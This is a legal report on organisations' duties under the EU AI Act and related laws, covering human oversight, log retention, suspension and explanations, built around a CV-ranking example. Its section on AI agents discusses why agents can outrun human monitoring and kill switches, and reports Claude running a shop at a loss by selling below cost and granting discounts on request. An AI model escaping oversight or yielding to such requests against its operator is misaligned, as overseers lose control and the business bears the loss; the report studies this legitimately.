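# Duties of organisations that use AI systems: human oversight, log retention, suspension and explanations to affected persons

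## Who must oversee, record, stop and explain, and from when

Employers, banks, universities and welfare offices use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a place or a payment. Several legal systems place duties on the organisation that uses such a system, separate from the duties of the company that built it. This report covers four of these duties, which are to put competent people in charge of the system, keep the records it generates, stop using it when it poses a risk, and explain its decisions to the people they affect. All four appear in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2018, an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has restricted decisions made by machines alone. Most of the AI Act's duties on users do not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to December 2027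 and, for some systems, to August 2028.

### An employer, a software company and an applicant

Suppose a private employer in the EU buys a CV-ranking system from a software company. The system scores each application against the job description and shows a recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can open any CV and depart from the ranking. The recruiter rejects an applicant ranked near the bottom.

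Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it developed the system, or had someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, which the Act defines as any person or body, public or private, that uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The recruiter works under the employer's authority and so is not a deployer, but an agency that ran the tool on its own account would be. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output inside it.

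The rejected applicant is an affected person. The Act does not define that term, though under Article 2 it applies to affected persons located in the EU. In this report, an affected person is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system.

### Which systems are high-risk

The four duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under EU product-safety law, as some medical devices do. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III to the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Employment includes recruitment, and the European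 Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the software in the example is not exempt just because the employer uses it as an aid and a recruiter makes the decision. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and human involvement does not change that purpose. Article 14 of the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the guidelines state that a provider cannot take a system out of the class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

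One of the draft's examples is a matching tool similar to the CV ranker above. It produces scores, a list of the top five candidates, or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters can review and override its recommendations, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. It is enough that the tool "appreciably influences" the process, even if it does not determine who gets the job.

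There is an exit, which the Commission calls the filter. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does one of four modest things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a proper human review follows;
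- prepares the ground for an assessment.

How people work with the system can matter, but only as evidence that its task is of one of these kinds. The European Commission reads all four narrowly. Software that converts CVs into a standard format may qualify, but scoring or ranking them is more than a procedural task, and producing a specific recommendation on a case is more than preparation. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the line can be fine, since in the draft CV parsers and interview schedulers come under the filter but ranking tools do not.

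These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. This probably matters little for the CV ranker, because Article 6(3) excludes any system that profiles people from its exemption from high-risk status. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, and scoring applicants for their suitability seems clearly to fit that definition. A more lenient final text would therefore help makers of parsers and schedulers more than makers of rankers.

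### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to such a system that leaves it high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Changing the purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. For example, instead of the employer buying a CV ranker, a manager might set up a general-purpose chatbot to sift applications. Data Protection Report treats that as a change of purpose that can make the employer a provider, and advises deployers to have policies and, ideally, technical controls to prevent it. A provider must run a risk-management process for the product, write its technical documentation, assess and declare its conformity with the Act, affix the CE mark and register the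 system in an EU database. Most employers cannot do this for a model that another company trained.

The original supplier then ceases to be the provider of that specific system. It must still help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A supplier of general-purpose tools thus has a reason to exclude recruitment in its terms of service. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit the value of such exclusions. If a supplier presents its tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the supplier's marketing promotes those uses. On that reading, the chatbot was high-risk from the start, its supplier remains the provider,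 and the employer that sifts CVs with it is an ordinary deployer. Whether the supplier or the employer has the heavier duties may therefore depend on the supplier's marketing.

### The four duties

Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26, and the European Commission's page *Article 26* has the full text. The right to an explanation is in Article 86.

| Duty | Provision | What the deployer must do |
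|---|---|---|
| Oversee | Article 26(2) | Assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Record | Article 26(6) | Keep the system's automatic logs, so far as it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Stop | Article 26(5) | Monitor the system; on finding reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk, inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use |
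| Explain | Articles 26(11) and 86 | Tell people that they are subject to the system's use; on request, explain its role and the main elements of the decision |

The authority in the third row is the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Under Article 26, deployers must also, among other things, follow the provider's instructions and, where they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives.

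Article 26(11) applies to Annex III systems that make decisions about people or "assist in making" them. An employer that uses such a system to rank CVs must therefore tell applicants about it, even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 has applied since May 2018, and it covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Because the decision must be solely automated, Article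 22 does not apply if the recruiter takes a meaningful part in rejecting the applicant, but it may apply if the recruiter merely clicks through the ranking. The AI Act's duties apply in both cases. The Act also leaves the GDPR intact, so an employer can owe duties under both laws for the same rejection.

### When the duties begin

Under the original timetable, deployers of Annex III systems, such as the CV ranker, would have had to comply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and here called the 2026 amendment, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed the date by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 26, so its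 starting date is a separate matter.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still working on the rest. The standards are mainly for providers, but they also affect deployers, because Article 26 ties much of what a deployer must do to the provider's instructions for use, and deployers cannot follow these until providers have written them.

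### Systems already in use

Many systems will not be covered from the December 2027 starting date. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before that date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. If the software company first sold its CV ranker in 2026 and does not significantly change the design, the employer could still use it to rank applicants in 2029 without owing any of the duties in Article 26.

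The exemption may also cover copies sold after the date. Cooley reads it as applying to a type and model, so if one unit lawfully reached the market before the date, the provider may keep selling others like it as long as the design stays materially the same. On that reading, an employer that bought its first copy in 2028 would presumably be exempt too.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the Act equates this in substance with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to systems from before the starting date, because they may never have had a conformity assessment. Software companies update their products often, so few systems that rank job applicants are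 likely to go unchanged for years, but it is unclear whether, for instance, retraining the model on newer hiring data would end the exemption.

Article 111(2) requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case". Cooley lists this as a new, extended deadline for all such systems, but it seems to be neither new nor that broad. The European Commission gives the same date in its account of the article before the amendment, and the requirement belongs to a paragraph about systems already on the market, where it limits how long their exemption lasts. A city council with an old, unchanged CV ranker therefore has until August 2030, while a private employer with the same system has no such deadline. A council that adopts a newly marketed ranker in 2028 must comply from the first day.

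### What guidance exists

The Act required the Commission to issue its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and extended the consultation to 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor's blog, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but no final version had appeared by early December. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list for 2026, which also included guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither these nor separate guidelines on Article 25 had appeared by then. Deployers therefore have to prepare for Article 26 from its text alone.

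Under a related duty in Article 27, some deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. The newest official help for deployers is a draft questionnaire for this assessment, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* of 16 November 2026 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV ranker does not have to make the assessment.

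### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. An employer with a turnover of EUR 2 billion could therefore be fined up to EUR 60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of EUR 8 million up to EUR 240,000.

When setting the amount of a fine, the authority must consider, among other things, whether the breach was intentional or negligent, what the deployer did to limit the harm, and whether another authority has already fined the deployer for the same conduct. It must also consider how it learned of the breach, especially whether the deployer reported it, which gives deployers some reason to report their own breaches. Fines may be less of a risk for public bodies, because each member state decides to what extent its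 own authorities can be fined, and fines on EU institutions are capped at EUR 750,000.

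## What the law means by meaningful human oversight

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign suitable people to oversee it. Data-protection law has an older test, which is whether a human took a real part in a particular decision. People use "meaningful human oversight" for both, but an organisation can meet one requirement without meeting the other.

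### What the provider must build

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Article 14(4) lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

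- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
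- (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

For the CV ranker, (a) might mean that the recruiter knows the tool handles career breaks badly, and would notice if the share of women near the top of the list fell after an update. The recruiter already has (d), at least formally, because the software lets them depart from the ranking. A stop function is easy to provide, since a safe state could be an unranked list with no rejection emails sent.

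A provider can encourage awareness of automation bias, for example by putting a warning on the screen or making a recruiter record a view before seeing the score, but cannot guarantee it, because awareness is a state of mind. Article 14(4)(b) also concerns only awareness and does not require overseers to succeed in resisting the bias.

Correct interpretation may be the hardest of the five for makers of current CV rankers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with compliance and software staff at an Italian bank and describe a typical pipeline. Software extracts the text of CVs and job descriptions, turns it into lists of numbers, computes how similar each CV is to the job description, and ranks the applicants. A human then decides. Older tools compared weighted keywords, which is fairly transparent but misses much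 of the meaning. Newer ones use language models, often another company's, and the firm that sells the ranker may not get enough technical information from that company to explain the scores. The recruiter then has even less information. If the software extracted the text of a CV incorrectly because of its unusual layout, the recruiter can't distinguish the resulting low score from any other. Punzi and colleagues argue this from the structure of the supply chain and have not yet measured how much it affects recruiters, but it is hard to see how someone could correctly interpret a score that the seller cannot explain.

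Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt from this rule. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output of any other high-risk system.

### What the deployer must organise

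The Act does not define the competence, training, authority and support that overseers must have under Article 26(2). The most natural reading is that they need enough of each to use the five abilities in Article 14(4).

Competence presumably covers both the subject and the system. A recruiter with twenty years' experience may be an excellent judge of CVs and still not know what the system's score measures, while a data analyst may understand the score but know little about recruitment. The employer closes such gaps through training.

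Authority is the power to depart from the output and have that decision stand. If a recruiter needs a manager's signature to interview a low-ranked applicant but not to follow the ranking, overriding the system takes more effort than agreeing with it. The AI Act gives overseers no special protection against an employer who dislikes how often they override the system.

Support is the vaguest of the four terms and may be the most expensive to provide, because it must include enough time for the review. A recruiter with 400 applications and four hours has 36 seconds for each, which is too short for a proper review however well trained the recruiter is.

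In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that these rules require too little of deployers. On their reading, the provider must specify oversight measures, but the deployer has no clear duty to implement them. The deployer's only explicit oversight obligation is to assign competent people. They find this hard to justify, since deployers are closest to what the system does in practice.

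The Act's text seems somewhat stricter than that. Under Article 13(3)(d), the instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and under Article 26(1) the deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows the instructions. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for implementing the measures that the provider indicated, which suggests that implementing them is not optional. The criticism is stronger where the instructions require little more than that a qualified person review the results, because an employer that assigns such a person has then done most of what the Act requires.

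Deployers that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 have to describe in it their human oversight and what they will do if a risk materialises, including their internal governance and complaint procedures. According to the European Commission, the draft template of November 2026 follows the structure of Article 27(1), and the final version will be compulsory. Deployers will have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when any element of it changes. The template's questions may still change, because the Commission has invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to test the draft on their own systems.

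This could be useful to regulators, who would have a written account of a bank's oversight to compare with what its staff actually do.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether a human took part in the decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish this participation from oversight by what happens when the human does nothing.

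In one arrangement, the system cannot produce a decision unless a human acts. In the other, the system produces decisions by default, and a human can prevent or change them. On a well-known scale of automation levels, a level 5 computer acts if the human approves, while a level 6 computer gives the human a limited time to veto. An inattentive human at level 6 therefore lets every decision through.

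The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require human review before a decision takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Baum and Laux read this as a demanding standard, under which the overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so that oversight substantially reduces the system's risks.

A person can therefore approve every decision without overseeing any of them. Suppose a recruiter must click "confirm" before each rejection goes out, and confirms 300 of them in ten minutes. The same 300 people would have been rejected without the recruiter. Now suppose an HR manager reviews only 30 of the 300 rejections, chosen partly at random and partly because the score conflicts with the applicant's qualifications. The manager knows how the tool tends to fail and can reverse a result or stop the tool for all vacancies. The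 manager takes no part in the other 270 decisions but may well catch a fault that affects them.

The manager's review can help these applicants only if the employer holds the rejection emails until the manager has finished. A later review can improve only the next round, and alone it would probably not satisfy Article 14(4)(d), under which someone must be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular situation.

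The distinction does not fit either law perfectly. Article 14 itself contains a gate, the two-person check for biometric matches, and Baum and Laux say they do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms. Courts and regulators have generally not accepted a token human as taking part under Article 22, so that article is stricter in practice than its wording. The distinction is still useful because it shows why adding a signature to a process may not improve oversight.

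### The tests in other laws

Other legal systems use one or the other of these ideas, and some combine them.

| Law | What the human must do | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in the decision | Whether the restriction applies |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Have "meaningful human involvement" in the decision | Whether the safeguards for automated decisions apply |
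| California's privacy regulations | Know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision | Whether the rules on automated decisions apply |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Whether the provider and deployer comply |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Manage and supervise high-impact AI | Whether the operator complies |
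| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Oversee the systems, take the most serious decisions, and review decisions on request | Whether the platform complies |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Review an adverse decision on appeal, if technically feasible | Whether the deployer complies |

Under the GDPR, the UK Act and the California regulations, an organisation that involves a human has fewer duties, so it has a reason to claim as much human involvement as it can. Under the AI Act, involving a human does not reduce an organisation's duties.

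The UK Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

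California's test is the most specific of these, and all three of its parts must be met. A reviewer who understands the score and has full authority, but looks only at the score, does not count as human involvement. The state's privacy agency completed the regulations in September 2025, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

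South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and treats hiring as a possible high-impact use. Article 34 requires human management and supervision but, unlike the EU AI Act, does not list what the supervisor must be able to do. The duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. An employer that buys a candidate-ranking tool for its own hiring looks more like a user under the Korean definitions, in which case it would not owe this duty.

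The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery firms. Under Article 10, platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and must evaluate the effects of the systems' decisions on workers at least every two years. Overseers need competence, training and authority, as under the AI Act. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing the job, including for overriding decisions. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country has done so, its workers generally cannot rely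 on these rules directly against a private platform.

Colorado's 2024 law was nearly the first broad American statute of this kind. It let people appeal a decision against them if a high-risk system had contributed to it, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then returned to the subject in its 2026 session, so the 2024 wording is better read as an early model than as current Colorado law.

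### The recruiter under each test

Suppose the recruiter in the running example opens the twenty highest-ranked CVs, picks five people to interview, and rejects everyone else with one click, including the applicant near the bottom of the list.

This decision would probably fail all three tests of involvement. It would fail under Article 22 because the ranking alone determined the result. A human pressed the button, but nobody considered this applicant. It would fail the UK test because profiling produced almost the whole decision. If the employer were hiring in California, the recruiter would fail the second part of the test there, having analysed no other information about the applicant. The recruiter's careful work on the top twenty does not help, because it concerned other people's applications.

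Under the AI Act, whether the employer met its oversight duty depends on whether it assigned someone to oversee the ranker, what that person knows, and whether they have the time and power to act. If an HR manager checks low-ranked applications before the rejections go out and can stop the tool, the employer could meet the duty even though no human read this CV.

Suppose the recruiter reads every CV, with the score beside it, and often departs from the ranking. The employer passes the involvement tests, but it is less clear that the recruiter is a good overseer. They see one vacancy at a time and may not notice that the tool marks down graduates of foreign universities across forty vacancies. After a year of using the tool, their own idea of a strong CV may partly come from it. Baum and Laux discuss the problem of one person being both decision-maker and overseer. They suggest adding an independent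 overseer who looks at patterns across decisions, or designing the system to show where the human's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The employer could, for instance, have recruiters assess a sample of CVs before they see the scores. Article 26(2) does not expressly require any of this, but a single recruiter working through a list would struggle to do the monitoring described in Article 14(4)(a).

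### The proposed reform of GDPR Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package that is separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The proposal would reword it to state that such decisions are allowed in the cases that are now exceptions. The Court of Justice already read the current wording as a prohibition with exceptions in its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, so the rewording may matter less than it seems to.

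The more important change concerns contracts. At present, an employer that automatically rejects applicants faces the argument that automation cannot be necessary for entering into a contract if a human could do the same work. The Commission's text would remove that argument, because an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. The employer would still have to show some kind of necessity and offer human intervention afterwards.

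The Council, which represents the member states, resisted part of this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later compromise draft dated 21 May, again describes the article as a right. But its explanatory recital appears to keep the Commission's looser exception for contracts, since it says that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent an automated one.

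The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's news report the next day, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not Article 22. If the October position follows the May draft, the Council and the Commission differ on the wording of the right but agree on the change that matters most to employers.

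The European Parliament may be more cautious. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from two committees in June that largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions. As of late October, the Parliament still had to settle its position before the three institutions could negotiate. The current Article 22 applies until they agree on a text.

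None of these drafts would remove the oversight duties in the AI Act. But if the contract exception becomes looser, more applicants could lawfully receive a decision that no human made, and their protection would depend more on whoever oversees the system.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An employer might ask one to run a recruitment round, including filtering the applicants and choosing the tools to check their credentials. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) does not fit such systems, because it assumes that people can follow what the system is doing in real time and that it is technically possible to halt or reverse its actions.

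They give several reasons for doubt. Agents can act faster than people can follow, and may interact with other agents. An automatic kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it, and an agent in a new situation may do something nobody anticipated. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which does not always exist. If a hiring agent contacts an applicant's current employer for a reference, stopping the agent afterwards does not help the applicant. Close supervision also costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

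An overseer may also struggle to know when to intervene if the harm builds up over many small decisions. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money over a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Newer models did better. In the original trial, each sale was trivial and the problem was the pattern, so it is not obvious at which sale an overseer should have stopped the model.

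Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept much of this diagnosis. They argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of an agent, and that reviewing only overall patterns can come too late. They therefore propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" of rules, values, limits, and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a human. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person reads the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

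The hiring agent's agenda might allow it to schedule interviews and request missing documents, forbid it to reject anyone or contact third parties, and require it to pass an application to the recruiter if the applicant mentions a disability. If the logs then show that the agent kept offering the worst interview times to applicants with children, the recruiter would add a rule about that.

Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14. In their view, inspecting the agent's record supports monitoring under point (a), and stating the agenda as reasons helps with interpretation under (c). The power to revise the agenda, together with automatic tripwires and handovers, supports overriding and stopping under (d) and (e). The argument is plausible for monitoring but weaker for overriding, because Article 14(4)(d) concerns particular situations, and rules written in advance help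 there only if the agent recognises the situation and hands it over. Baum and colleagues present advance limits as a complement to intervention during use, and the text of Article 14 seems to require both.

The approach would also give deployers more work. Writing the agenda could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26, while the provider would have to build a system that can follow one. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification under Article 25. If it did, an employer that tried to oversee its agent well could become the agent's provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

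There are two larger problems. Their analysis of responsibility covers a single person supervising an agent, and they say it does not yet extend to institutions in charge of one, although most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. They also concede that current agents do not seem to meet their conditions, and that documented agendas and inspections could become a ritual that gives only the appearance of control. They conclude that if advance oversight is necessary and agents cannot yet support it, organisations should put off high-risk uses until agents can.

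Gardhouse and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from similar facts that policymakers need to change course. That may be right as policy, but Article 14 currently has no exception for systems that are too fast or too complicated to oversee. An employer that wants an agent to run its hiring would have to restrict what the agent can do until someone can oversee it.

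## Which logs a user must keep, for how long, and what they can prove

An HR manager who wants to know whether a CV ranker marks down foreign degrees needs a record of its past scores. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may need the same record a year or more later, and so may the employer's lawyers. The AI Act requires providers to build systems that generate such logs and deployers to keep them, but its rules meet the manager's needs better than the applicant's.

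### What the system must record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. In the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, the recorded events must be relevant to three tasks:

- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

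All three concern how the system behaves. Settling a dispute with an affected person is not among them.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The log of a system that ranks CVs does not have to identify the recruiter. Individual scores are probably relevant to monitoring such a system, since a skewed ranking is hard to detect without them, but the Act lets the provider decide whether to log them.

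### Logs on the vendor's servers

Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26(6) the deployer, to keep the automatic logs that are "under their control". The Act does not define control. An employer that runs the ranker on its own servers plainly controls the logs. If the vendor hosts the software and the recruiter uses it through a browser, the logs are on the vendor's machines, and it is less clear who controls them.

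Control could mean possession, in which case the vendor must keep the logs and the employer must keep only those it has downloaded. It could also include logs the employer can retrieve by contractual or technical means. The wider reading fits the rest of the Act better. Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 26(1), which obliges deployers to follow the instructions, refers expressly to the paragraph on logs. If the instructions require monthly exports, an employer that never exports the logs can hardly argue that it had no control over them.

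Data-protection law can also give the employer some control over the log entries about its own applicants. The vendor of a hosted ranker usually processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, and Article 28 of the GDPR then lets the employer choose whether the vendor returns or deletes the data when the contract ends. The vendor may still keep whatever EU law obliges it to keep, which should include the logs it must hold under Article 19 of the AI Act.

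An employer may lose access to the logs when its contract with the vendor ends. The vendor complies with Article 19 if it keeps them for six months after the employer leaves, and the article does not oblige it to hand them over. Article 18(2) requires member states to have rules that keep a bankrupt vendor's technical documentation available to the authorities, but there is no such provision for logs. The employer can avoid most of these problems by securing a contractual right to export the logs in a usable format during the contract and at its end.

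It is not clear how many organisations comply. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations. Most of the mid-sized companies had retention policies, but they often could not prove that the policies covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. Sharma runs a consultancy and gives no counts, so this is an informed impression.

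### How long a deployer must keep them

Article 26(6) sets a minimum of six months, and the deployer must judge whether the system's purpose requires a longer period. The Act does not state when the period starts, but the most natural reading is that it starts when the system generates the log entry.

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, however, lets an organisation keep personal data, such as a log of applicants' scores, in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. Article 26(6) of the AI Act allows other laws, in particular data-protection law, to set a different retention period, so in theory the GDPR could shorten the six-month minimum. This seems unlikely to happen often, because the GDPR sets no fixed periods and accepts a legal obligation as a ground for processing. The data-protection blog datenschutz notizen similarly treats the six-month minimum as support for the argument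 that keeping the logs is necessary, but notes that the organisation must still weigh what the data contain.

After six months, the employer has no statutory retention period to rely on. It would struggle to justify keeping every score for ten years in case it proved useful. It would have a much better reason to keep the scores until applicants could no longer sue, since the GDPR lets organisations refuse to erase data they need for legal claims. No employer can rely on the six-month minimum before December 2027, and employers with an older ranker that is exempt from Article 26 cannot rely on it after that date either. In both cases, the employer needs another justification from the first day.

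A separate provision requires financial institutions subject to EU governance rules to keep the logs as part of the documentation they already hold under financial services law, so the retention period depends on that law. Investment firms, for example, must keep recordings of client calls about orders for five years. The provision applies based on the type of institution rather than the type of system, so it seems to cover a bank's CV ranker as well as its credit-scoring model, although financial law has no obvious retention period for the scores of rejected job applicants. Under Article 74(6), the financial regulator enforces the AI Act only for systems directly connected with financial services, so a different authority supervises the bank's use of the CV ranker.

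### Six months and the time for a discrimination claim

Suppose the ranker scores an applicant on 10 January 2028 and the applicant receives a rejection on 10 May. If the employer keeps logs only for the minimum period, it can delete the entry on 10 July.

Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, as it stood at the start of 2026, a rejected applicant had two months from receiving the rejection to claim compensation from the employer, then three months from making the claim to sue. In the example, the employer could delete the log on the last day for making the claim, three months before the last day for suing. If the employer had rejected the applicant within a month of the scoring, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would just have covered both steps. Germany's federal anti-discrimination commissioner has called for extending the initial two months to twelve, which would put most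 claims beyond that minimum.

In France the mismatch is much larger. The Labour Code gives a victim of discrimination five years from discovering it to seek damages. The French applicant could sue in May 2033 or later, nearly five years after the employer was free to delete the score.

Early deletion can also hurt the employer. Under the EU's equality directives, if an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. In its *Meister* judgment of 2012, the Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to disclose any information may be one of those facts. It is an open question whether routine deletion after six months would count in the same way, but an employer without logs would have little evidence for its defence.

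Under Article 18 of the GDPR, an applicant who needs data for a legal claim can require the organisation to keep them, even if the organisation has no further use for them. This works only if the applicant asks before the organisation deletes the data, and many applicants will not suspect anything until later.

### Retention periods elsewhere

Other laws differ in what the organisation must keep as well as in how long.

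| Rule | What the organisation must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | The system's automatic logs, so far as the deployer controls them | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's technical documentation | Ten years after the system reaches the market or enters service |
| US federal rules for private employers | Applications and other hiring records | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
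| California's employment rules | Hiring records, including data from automated systems | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Documents that show the operator's safety measures | Apparently five years, under the enforcement decree |

California's rule is probably the most useful to a rejected applicant. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted it separately from the privacy regulations on automated decisions, and it has applied since October 2025. Its four-year retention period covers data that go into an automated system or result from its use, and data used to customise the system for a particular employer. Californians generally have three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency and a further year to sue once the agency permits it, so the retention period matches the time for a claim fairly well. The period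 runs from the hiring decision if that comes after the record was made, so a score does not expire before the applicant can act on it.

South Korea's retention period is longer still, at five years, but it applies to documents showing that the operator took precautions. An operator could keep all of these documents and still have no record of how its system scored a particular person.

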